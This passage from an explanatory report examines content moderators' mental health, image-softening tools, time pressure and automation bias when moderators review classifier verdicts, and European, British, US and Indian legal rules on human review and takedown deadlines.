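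Surveys of volunteers have a milder form of the same problem. In an earlier anonymous online survey by Spence and other researchers, which moderators found themselves, 34.6 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The figure was 24.4 per cent in Spence and DeMarco's survey of one company, which 80 per cent of its moderators answered. Those moderators were also younger and newer to the job, so recruitment may not explain the whole difference. Chance also matters in a sample as small as Gauthier and colleagues' US group, which had one case among 19 people. Even if the 19 were a random sample, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 26 per cent. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a single patient in Barcelona, which establishes that moderators can develop PTSD but not how often they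 do.

The legal outcomes also leave open whether moderation work causes mental illness. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to thousands of American moderators, but because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the work had caused their illnesses. A Spanish court did rule that one moderator's mental health condition came from the work. Other cases include Christopher Gray's suit in Ireland and one that Foxglove was preparing in 2025 over the Accra office in Ghana. In 2026 Abdelkadir and colleagues described African moderators' legal action against platforms and vendors as ongoing.

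### Does harm change decisions?

None of the four papers compares moderators' symptoms with their accuracy scores. A vendor such as TaskUs, which surveys its staff's health and has to meet its clients' quality standards, could do so with the moderators' consent. Until someone does, the case for a link between harm and bad decisions depends on indirect evidence about fatigue, numbing, avoidance and turnover.

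Psychological harm most plausibly affects moderators' work through fatigue. More than two-thirds of the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study reported at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach problems, which probably affect some decisions made in 20 seconds. The researchers suggest that slower reactions and lower efficiency could show when a moderator needs a break, but they did not test this. Long shifts and high quotas can also tire people who see nothing disturbing, so a study would have to separate the effects of workload from those of disturbing content.

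The evidence for numbing is mostly testimony. A former Meta moderator whom Abdelkadir and colleagues call Samuel said that extreme material comes to seem normal. Another, Nathan, said that a road crash became "just funny" and unreal, which he called a coping mechanism. A moderator in that state might leave up a video that should be removed. Other moderators described becoming afraid of strangers, which might instead make an ambiguous threat look real. Interviews can't show which effect is stronger or whether either changes decisions. In *Awe versus Aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and those who had done the job longest had the strongest negative experience, which simple numbing would not produce.

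There is better data on avoidance. In studies by Gauthier and colleagues and by Spence and DeMarco, avoidant coping, which includes denial and substance use, was associated with worse symptoms. In the US sample, it also predicted worse symptoms three months later. But the questionnaire measures how people deal with stress in general. It doesn't record whether a moderator looked away, muted the sound or skipped the worst part of a video, although moderation software could log some of this.

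Turnover would lower the quality of decisions if new moderators make more mistakes. In a workforce of constant size, the share still learning is roughly the learning period divided by the average length of stay. If the rules take three months to learn, one moderator in eight is a beginner when the average stay is two years, and one in four when it is one year. Spence and DeMarco's moderators had been in the role for 21 months on average, and about half of the African sample had worked for two years or less, but neither figure is a turnover rate. Moderators also leave because a contract ends or an office closes, so even a reliable turnover rate would not show how many left because of harm.

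### Blurred and grey images

Blurring an image shows the moderator less of what is disturbing but may also hide what decides the case. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested this with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Each worker sorted nine images into categories such as nudity, graphic content and safe. A medium blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. Workers who could clear part of a strong blur by moving the mouse over it were as accurate as those who saw unblurred images, and about as fast.

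Das and colleagues conclude that adjustable blur also reduces the emotional impact. But they gave participants about 14 minutes for nine images and a survey. The time it takes to uncover an image could matter more when moderators have 21 seconds per item, and a moderator who has to uncover most of an image gets little protection.

In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan reported in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* that Google had tried both greyscale and blurred images with its own moderators in live review queues. After two weeks with ordinary images, 76 moderators worked in greyscale for two weeks and 37 worked with blur. Greyscale increased moderators' positive feelings, and they still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blur reduced positive feelings and frustrated moderators. Neither changed negative feelings. Everyone saw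 the ordinary images first, so a change in the queue between the two periods could have affected the results.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to view ordinary, greyscale or blurred images in a simulated moderation task. Neither greyscale nor blurring reduced the effect on mood or anxiety, or the intrusive memories that followed. The researchers suggest that people may have imagined the details they could not see. In a second experiment, 365 people could choose the format, and they chose blur 14 per cent of the time and greyscale 16 per cent. The first experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, because the researchers excluded participants who misjudged too many of the clear cases.

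Working moderators have another reason to choose the unaltered image. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a tool that greyed out part of an image made her likely to miss a violation and lose accuracy. If a moderator's job or bonus depends on their accuracy score, they have an incentive to turn the tool off. A platform could test this by comparing how often moderators use the tool on audited and unaudited queues.

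Some designs try to preserve more detail. Blur reduced negative feelings by 26 per cent on average in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), but made images much harder to interpret. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions*, applying a cartoon effect to videos and inserting pleasant videos between the others both reduced moderators' negative emotions. Pleasant images during breaks barely helped the experienced moderators in *Awe versus Aww*. For text, *HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that softened hateful wording. Moderators stayed accurate, but their mood and fatigue did not improve.

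Adjustable blur and greyscale therefore seem unlikely to reduce accuracy much, while fixed blur probably does. No one knows whether any of them prevents illness. Even in Google's test, the most realistic of these, moderators worked with the altered images for only two weeks.

### Counselling and exposure limits

In 2019, Facebook introduced controls that let moderators blur images and video or mute the sound. Chris Harrison, a psychologist on its resiliency team, said simply having these options helps because it gives moderators more control. Facebook has also cited the healthcare and wellness time its vendors provide. TaskUs says it pays moderators to attend resilience sessions during their shifts, and that attendance is between 80 and 90 per cent.

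High attendance at counselling sessions shows that moderators had time to go, but not that the sessions helped. One former TikTok moderator in Africa said team managers forced people to attend counselling "just because it's a process". At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their distress was not significantly lower. Sixty-one per cent said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, though distress may make people more likely to worry about it.

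All 15 people Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their employers' programmes unhelpful, and a main reason was the lack of confidentiality. Several said that what they told counsellors reached managers. Tanisha, a current TikTok moderator, calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 of the more than 200 people on a shift each day in 20-minute sessions. Half-hour sessions would reduce that to 28. Each moderator could still have a session roughly every five to seven shifts if therapists filled every slot, so trust may be a bigger obstacle than capacity. The interviewees asked for independent therapists, which would address the lack of trust more directly than hiring more in-house staff.

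The evidence on exposure limits is mixed. In Gauthier and colleagues' samples, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material did not predict PTSD or depression. Most participants spent around four hours or less on it, perhaps because employers had set a cap, so hours may have varied too little to reveal an effect. Spence and DeMarco compared people with very different exposure and found that those who saw distressing material daily scored between four and five points higher on CORE-10 than those who saw it less often. The two results are compatible if daily exposure does harm but an extra hour within a narrow range makes little difference.

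A limit on graphic material also raises staffing costs. If moderators can spend only four hours of an eight-hour shift on graphic posts, that queue needs twice as many people. The platform can move them to milder queues for the other four hours, but they have to learn more of the rulebook. The limit also doesn't give moderators any rest if their employer counts every pause against them. Bogale, a current TikTok moderator, said that after he finished his 20 or so reported videos for the hour, he kept refreshing an empty queue to keep his utilisation score up.

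## What time pressure and machine verdicts do to a moderator's judgement

Even a rested moderator may miss a classifier's mistake if they have too little time or have already seen the classifier's answer. A moderator with less time gathers less information, reading the comment but not the thread, or watching only a few seconds of the video. A moderator who sees a verdict tends to start from it and depart from it only if something prompts them to, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough independent checking.

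Accepting a machine's verdict can be reasonable. If a classifier is right about 80 per cent of the posts it flags, a moderator who knows nothing else about a flagged post should confirm the flag. To justify clearing the post, the moderator needs evidence that is more than four times as likely if the post is innocent as if it breaks the rule. Finding such evidence takes time, so a hurried moderator may confirm a wrong flag while reasoning correctly, and hiding the verdict would do little to help. A moderator anchored by the verdict sees the evidence but gives it too little weight, so extra time may not help.

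### A thousand flagged posts

In a hypothetical example, a classifier removes 1,000 posts, of which 800 break the rules and 200 do not. Without review, the platform wrongly removes 200 posts.

A careful moderator clears 70 per cent of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the right ones. This restores 140 innocent posts and 40 that break the rules. It leaves 60 wrongful removals and adds 40 wrongful restorations, so total errors fall from 200 to 100.

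A hurried moderator clears only 20 per cent of the wrong flags and the same 5 per cent of the right ones. This restores 40 innocent posts and 40 that break the rules, so the total number of errors stays at 200 even though the platform has paid for 1,000 decisions.

The hurried moderator still reversed 80 removals, or 8 per cent, though half of those reversals were mistakes. The platform could therefore truthfully say that its moderators overrule the software.

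More generally, let *p* be the precision of the flags, *a* the share of wrong flags that the moderator clears, and *b* the share of right flags that the moderator clears. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*a* / *b* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

At 80 per cent precision the right-hand side is 4, equal to the hurried moderator's ratio. At 95 per cent it is 19, above the careful moderator's 14. The table shows how the same two moderators would handle 1,000 flags at different levels of precision.

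| Precision of the flags | Errors without review | Errors after careful review | Errors after hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 380 | 145 | 335 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 125 |
| 95% | 50 | 63 | 88 |

At 95 per cent precision, even the careful moderator introduces more errors than they fix, because wrongly reversing 5 per cent of 950 correct flags adds about 48 errors, while catching 70 per cent of 50 wrong flags removes only 35. A platform that improves its classifier therefore needs more discerning reviewers or has to give them more time. But the reviewers may get worse, since research cited by Naito shows that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

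The 62 per cent row comes from real data on hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average across languages, 38 per cent of the tweets with the highest hate scores (the top 0.5 per cent) were merely offensive, meaning they contained profane or aggressive language but did not target a protected group. With so many wrong flags, even the hurried moderator prevents some errors. But offensive tweets look a lot like hateful ones, so a moderator in a hurry might clear fewer than 20 per cent of the wrong flags.

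### Less time, less evidence

People take longer to decide when the most obvious cue does not distinguish the options. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, timed 1,854 people as they each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair more likely to break a hate speech policy based on X's. The posts varied in their language and topic, the author's race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. People took about 31 per cent longer when both posts contained the same slur than with other pairs. They took 69 per cent longer when neither post contained a slur than when one contained a racist slur and the other none.

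Davidson argues that when only one of the two posts contains a slur, people can choose without weighing anything else. Without that shortcut, they have to consider the topic, the author and the replies. The study set no time limit, showed no machine verdict and had no correct answers, so it can't show that haste causes mistakes. It does suggest which decisions a uniform time target would rush most. If a pair with one racist slur takes 20 seconds, a pair with no slurs takes about 34. A moderator held to 20 seconds would have to decide the second pair before they had fully weighed it, probably on the wording alone.

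Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners in the United States, which Naito cites, provides better evidence on haste. Examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents. They were professionals doing their own jobs, unlike the participants in most experiments on moderation.

The direction of the effect can probably be applied to moderators, with some care, but its size can't, because they have seconds for each decision instead of hours. An examiner has to find a reason to refuse a patent, so one who runs out of time before finding it will grant the patent. For a moderator, the decision that requires no further search depends on the queue. A hurried moderator would confirm a classifier's removal, but may leave a video up if a user has complained about it and it looks harmless. Haste could therefore cause too many removals in one queue and too few in another,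 and the platform's total number of removals might not change.

Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on a machine's verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rastogi and others in which people working with AI anchored more when they had less time to decide. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicts that people in a hurry will rely too much on advice they see before making up their own minds. In its pilot studies, many participants said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so an average effect may describe few individuals.

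### A suggestion on the screen

The damage from a wrong suggestion depends partly on how the software presents it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. For one group, the AI highlighted a single provision and gave a short reason for it. For a second group, it showed arguments for and against several provisions without selecting one. A third group had no AI. Each person in the two AI groups handled one post on which the AI was right and one on which the researchers had made it wrong.

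When the AI was wrong, 46 per cent of people who saw the single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74 per cent of those who saw arguments on both sides. The second group's arguments also favoured the wrong provision, so seeing the alternatives probably helped them. When the AI was right, 87 per cent of people with the single suggestion chose correctly, compared with 82 per cent of those with the arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. If all four rates are accurate, people choose correctly more often overall with the arguments unless the AI is right more than about 86 per cent of the time.

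Decisions also took longer with the arguments. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments and 204 with a single suggestion. Better classification did not make people more lenient either. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 92 per cent of the group with arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82 per cent of the group with a single suggestion, though this difference too could be due to chance.

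Suggestions of a closely related but wrong provision did the most damage, and irrelevant ones did the least. That is worrying for moderation, where many false flags, such as the offensive tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found, resemble real violations. But the gap of 28 percentage points is between two forms of help, so it doesn't measure how much worse people do with a wrong suggestion than with none.

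Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared annotators who saw labels suggested by GPT-4 with annotators who did not. The 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main dataset, 40 per cent of the labels overlapped with GPT-4's when annotators had no suggestions. The overlap was 81 to 87 per cent among those who saw the suggestions, depending on how they appeared on the screen.

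GPT-4's suggested labels didn't save annotators time. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt when working alone and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, though part of the increase was time spent on an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions.

People who move towards the model's labels are not necessarily wrong, because themes in a conversation are open to interpretation. But the shift distorts any measurement that treats their labels as the correct answers. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases that a system finds. The same GPT-4 output scored an average of 0.47 against answers from people working alone and 0.79 against answers from people who had seen its suggestions. A platform that lets auditors see a classifier's verdict could overestimate the classifier's precision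 in the same way. If a second moderator also sees the verdict, counting the two reviews as independent checks overstates how well the decision was checked.

The effort required to disagree with a machine also affects people's judgement. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures as well as flag them accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

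An emissions figure is either right or wrong, so accepting a false one in this task was an error. The result fits the behaviour of the moderators in India, who favoured whichever action took fewer steps. A platform that wants written reasons should therefore ask for them as often when moderators agree with the software as when they disagree.

People can also fail to benefit from a verdict that contains useful information. *ComplLLM* (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations between a person and a chatbot were toxic, using a larger pool's majority view as the correct answer. Everyone saw the label that one demographic group had given the conversation. With that label alone, accuracy was 49.8 per cent. When a model's prediction was added, accuracy was 48.2 per cent, although the prediction was the most informative help available. Adding specific cues that the group's label tended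 to miss raised accuracy to 60.9 per cent. A moderator may likewise benefit more from being told that a phrase threatens a named person than from seeing only a category and score, such as "violence, 0.93".

A good suggestion can improve judgement. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They tested whether people favoured a party for showing power, for example by citing the platform's rules or offering compensation. Half the participants worked alone and showed five such biases. The other half saw suggestions labelled as AI, which the researchers had written from the reasoning of human moderators. The suggestions eased most of the biases but introduced one and strengthened another. The researchers had chosen clear, well-reasoned suggestions, so a platform's own software might not do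 as well.

### Working moderators

Most of these experiments used paid online volunteers instead of working moderators. The volunteers had not learned a platform's rulebook, judged between 10 and 70 items instead of hundreds a day, and had no accuracy score to protect. Many also had far more time than the roughly 20 seconds that moderators report. Sekwenz and colleagues' participants typically spent more than three minutes on a post. Experience might help moderators resist a wrong verdict, while pace and fatigue might make them more likely to accept it, so the results could overstate or understate the problem.

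In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 working moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 text posts each. They saw 800 posts on their own, 800 with the text of the rule each post supposedly broke, and 800 with the harmful words highlighted and labelled. To simulate a classifier's mistakes, the researchers included posts that broke no rule (one in ten) and posts that broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation (another one in ten).

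The moderators averaged 18.14 seconds a post. Highlighting saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, but showing the text of the rule did not save time. Most moderators said they looked at the rule only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on posts that broke no rule or had the wrong explanation. Each setting produced about 2,000 judgements of posts that broke no rule, probably enough to detect a five-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

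This is the best evidence that experienced moderators can resist a machine's mistakes at close to their normal speed. But nobody set them a target, and the slowest averaged 45 seconds a post. The moderators also knew the researchers were timing them. Nine in ten posts broke the rules in every setting, so moderators had reason to expect a violation even when they saw no explanation. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding an explanation to a suspicious post, and reveals little about the effect of the flag itself. Crowdworkers supplied the answer key, and they may have been wrong where the moderators were right.

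The 1.34 seconds saved could give moderators more time for difficult posts. But if the employer shortens the time target by the same amount, the saving goes to the platform and moderators have no more time to think than before.

Moderators' own accounts suggest a different problem, which is that the tools can be so poor that moderators stop using them. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators for an article that also appeared as The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025). All but one said their AI tools made their work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a vendor in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80 per cent of the time and added, "We don't even look at them." Kevin, who screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, put the failure rate at up to 70 per cent. In one video, the software pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the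 speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour.

A classifier's errors can leave moderators less time to catch later ones. Kevin corrects the errors, which takes time from more urgent work. Michael Nkoko, a former moderator for a Meta vendor, said appeals against mistaken automatic removals added to his work while his daily quota still applied. Other people may let errors pass, as participants in Beck and colleagues' study did when corrections took effort.

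The failure rates are personal estimates, and moderators who expect AI to replace them have reason to judge it harshly. TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage and that new tools had to meet quality benchmarks. The tools may also have improved since 2025. Still, the moderators' accounts are compatible with the experiments. It is sensible to ignore suggestions that are usually wrong, and Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms people overall. The risk is that moderators keep ignoring a tool after it improves, or ignore its suggested labels while still trusting the flag that sent them the post.

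### Can people do what oversight asks?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules depend on abilities that people lack. If people can't reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, requiring their approval may make a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer. Naito traces a similar worry to Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves people to monitor a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways.

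The experiments only partly support Green's argument. Sekwenz and colleagues' participants were right less than half the time when a single suggestion was wrong, but people from the same pool did much better with a different screen. Snapchat's moderators did no worse with wrong explanations than with none. The ability to catch a machine's errors seems to depend heavily on how the task is designed, so a platform could improve it. Green's argument is still a good reason not to assume that reviewers will catch those errors.

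One remedy is to show moderators the classifier's verdict only after they have recorded their own decision, which they may then reconsider. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* cites evidence that this order reduces overreliance, but it also slows people down. The remedy works poorly in a queue that contains only automatic removals, because moderators know the verdict before they open the post. The platform would have to mix in posts that the classifier had passed. If these made up a third of the queue, moderators would have 50 per cent more posts to review, though they would also find some harmful posts that the classifier had missed.

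Another remedy is to send people only the cases that the machine is unsure about. In a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were more accurate than the AI on the cases where it was less confident. That supports giving such cases to people, but any AI advice they see on those cases is then the AI's least reliable. The machine's confident mistakes still escape review, and moderators need more time per post because the cases are harder.

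Giving difficult posts more time requires a good way to identify them. Davidson compared the time people took to judge pairs of posts with the length of the reasoning that six AI models wrote before answering. When the pairs were grouped by type of language, the types that took people longest also tended to produce the longest reasoning, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. For individual decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so the length of the reasoning accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in people's times. Reasoning length could help a platform decide which kinds of post need more time, but it would be a poor way to pick out individual difficult posts.

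Moderators could also decide for themselves when to rely on a model, by writing rules about which posts they trust it on, as *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposes. A version of the paper's model had already been tested on a Reddit community, where it reported comments it classified as toxic, but the moderators asked for it to be shut down because it raised too many false alarms. Reddit's volunteers could insist on that, whereas a vendor's employee usually has to use whatever tool the client supplies.

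A platform could also mix in test posts whose correct answers it already knows. Routine audits are a poor substitute. If a classifier's precision is 95 per cent, a weekly sample of 50 decisions contains only two or three wrong flags on average. A moderator who confirmed every flag would agree with a perfect auditor 95 per cent of the time. That was the target Facebook set in Phoenix, so such a moderator could keep the job.

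With 100 planted wrong flags, the platform could estimate the share that a moderator clears to within about 10 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to tell the careful moderator in the invented example from the hurried one. Reviewing the 100 posts at 20 seconds each would take 33 minutes, which the platform could spread over several weeks. Removals that specialists have already reversed would be a good source of wrong flags, provided they look like the rest of the queue. The platform would also need to plant correct flags, or a moderator could pass the test by clearing everything.

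Existing records could show whether an automated flag itself sways moderators. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) uses a similar method on Wikipedia, where software scores edits and flags those above certain cut-offs. Edits just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in how moderators treat them suggests that the flag affected their decisions. Social media platforms also have cut-offs, and where moderators review posts on both sides of one, a platform could compare their decisions without changing anyone's work or relying on volunteers.

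## What the law requires of human review

European and British law require some human involvement in certain moderation decisions. None of the main rules sets a minimum review time per case, although rushing makes it harder for a moderator to catch an automated system's mistake. Several laws set a maximum time for taking a post down.

### The Digital Services Act

The main rule on human review in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, concerns complaints. Under Article 20, users can contest a removal, a loss of visibility or a suspended account, and people who reported a post can contest a decision to leave it up. The platform must reply with a reasoned decision. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to make these decisions on complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and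 not solely by automated means.

The rule doesn't cover the original decision. A classifier may remove the comment under the holiday photograph without human involvement, but Article 17 requires the platform to give the author a statement of reasons and disclose in it whether it used automation. Under Article 16(6), a platform that uses software to handle a report of illegal content must also tell the person who sent the report that it did so.

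The Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified" or specify how close the supervision must be. It sets no minimum time per complaint and no maximum caseload, and it doesn't require the person in charge to read the language of the post. A platform that gave each complaint 20 seconds would not break any explicit rule on review time, but a user could argue that it had failed its duty to handle complaints diligently.

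Under Article 15, set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, platforms must also publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. They must include indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, in Hannes Snellman's text, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must further report the staff they dedicate to moderation in each official EU language, with those people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. The European Commission requires these reports at least every six months.

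The median time for complaints measures turnaround, which includes waiting, rather than handling time. If two complaints each wait a day, they look almost the same in the report even if one then gets 20 seconds of attention and the other gets ten minutes. Outsiders also can't calculate the average handling time from the staffing equation, because Article 42 requires the reports to include the number of moderators but not the hours they worked or the total number of items they reviewed.

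The published figures have also been inconsistent and short on detail, and platforms reported in such different ways that comparison was difficult, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission has since imposed a common template. Its *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to collect data for the template from July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026.

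A template makes figures easier to compare but does not help detect false ones. To detect them, the DSA relies partly on annual independent audits, which the largest platforms commission and pay for. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audit reports of 19 very large platforms and search engines and found significant discrepancies in how these services carried out their transparency duties. The auditors reported these problems, which is some evidence that their paying clients do not fully control them.

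Article 20(6) remains largely untested. The Commission issued its first decision finding a breach of the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists no decision on Article 20 up to February 2026, though the Commission had by then made preliminary findings against Meta's appeals process.

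### Real and token involvement

Data-protection law has a more developed test of whether a person took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

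Under the European data-protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Oversight has to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

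These criteria cover most of the four tests for nominal review. They address authority and information directly, and a review with no influence on the result would fail the disagreement test. They don't mention time, but a moderator needs enough of it to consider the relevant data.

Uber drivers brought the most useful case on token review. Uber had closed their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that a specialist team had examined the cases and that at least two employees had to agree before it dismissed anyone. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained, for example, what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

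The ruling matters for moderation because the court did not accept human review as sufficient in itself and required Uber to prove that its reviewers had contributed something. A platform that records only the category a moderator chose, as Meta did in the Taliban case, would find that hard to prove. But Uber's drivers lost their livelihoods, so a court might require less when someone loses a single post.

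Later in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier's score that moderators almost always follow. But the court was worried that customers could otherwise lose legal protection because Schufa and the lender were separate companies. That problem doesn't arise when a platform both scores a post and decides what to do with it.

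### Mekić against X

A Dutch court applied Article 22 directly to content moderation in 2024. In October 2023, Danny Mekić posted on X a link to a news story about European plans against child sexual abuse material, along with a critic's remark that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. X's software flagged the post as possible child exploitation and hid his account and posts from search. X did not tell him, and he learned of it from other users who had searched for him without success.

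X lifted the restriction after five days, when a further review found it was wrong, and again did not tell Mekić. X had said safeguards were meant to protect journalists and researchers from such mistakes. In court, its lawyers described Mekić as a journalist who was writing a doctorate on automated decision-making.

X argued that its decision to restrict Mekić's account was not automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The Amsterdam district court rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision itself (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It said human involvement would begin only when someone with the power to review and change the restriction assessed it, taking all relevant data into account. Under X's argument, hardly any decision would count as automated, because people design every classifier.

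The court also had to decide whether the restriction affected Mekić significantly, and found that it did because he used the account to promote himself professionally and a link to child abuse could have had serious consequences. It mentioned a possible report to an American child-protection organisation, though it found insufficient evidence that X had made one. An ordinary user whose joke is removed for five days would have a weaker claim, so Article 22 probably does not cover most removals of single posts.

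The judgment is clear about what human involvement requires, but the court did not have to apply that standard to a hurried review, because nobody had reviewed the restriction before X imposed it. The Uber ruling is therefore a better guide to whether 20 seconds of review would be enough.

Mekić also won a separate case under the DSA the next day. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* recounts that he represented himself in a small-claims procedure, and that the court found X had not properly explained the restriction or provided an adequate point of contact. A Belgian court ruled similarly under the GDPR, finding that Meta had not told a user about its automated decision-making or the logic behind it, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

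BDK Advokati notes that the Ghent court also found Meta had left out the expected consequences for the user. Without that information, a user may not know there is anything to contest.

X handed over its internal notes on Mekić's account but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of these redactions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because those times might help people who run bots. ICTRecht describes a dispute about access to the notes, not about what counts as human involvement. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling applied the existing right of access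 without reinterpreting it.

Access to such notes could still help expose nominal review. If the notes show that a person confirmed a restriction, the user can ask what that person looked at. But few users will pursue a court case for two and a half years to get this information.

### The British rules

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so token review does not count. The provision took effect in February 2026. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

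The same Act made automated decisions easier to justify. Companies can now generally use software alone to make significant decisions about people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A British platform therefore has less reason than before to have someone nominally review every decision, but it still needs someone capable of real review when a user asks for it.

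Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content, which have applied since March 2025, deal more directly with how platforms run moderation. A company that follows them counts as complying with the Online Safety Act duties they cover. Under the codes, large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and balance the two. They should train their moderators and provide enough resources to meet the targets, allowing for sudden surges and for the languages their users speak.

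The codes set no ratio of moderators to users and no minimum handling time, and they let each company choose its own targets and mix of people and software. A company could therefore set a low accuracy target, or measure accuracy by how often auditors agree with moderators, even if both make the same mistakes. The codes still improve on a speed target alone, because a company that speeds up its moderators is supposed to record what happens to accuracy.

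### Deadlines for taking posts down

Other laws limit how long a post can stay up. The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to comply with a removal order from a national authority. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to operate a removal procedure for intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. In February 2026, India shortened its limits from 36 hours to three for government and court orders, and from 24 hours to two for complaints about intimate images.

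| Law | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who has assessed the post by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | The authority |
| US Take It Down Act | Valid request from the person depicted, or a representative | 48 hours | Nobody independent |
| India's 2026 rules | Court or government order | 3 hours | The court or government |
| India's 2026 rules | Complaint about intimate images | 2 hours | Nobody independent |

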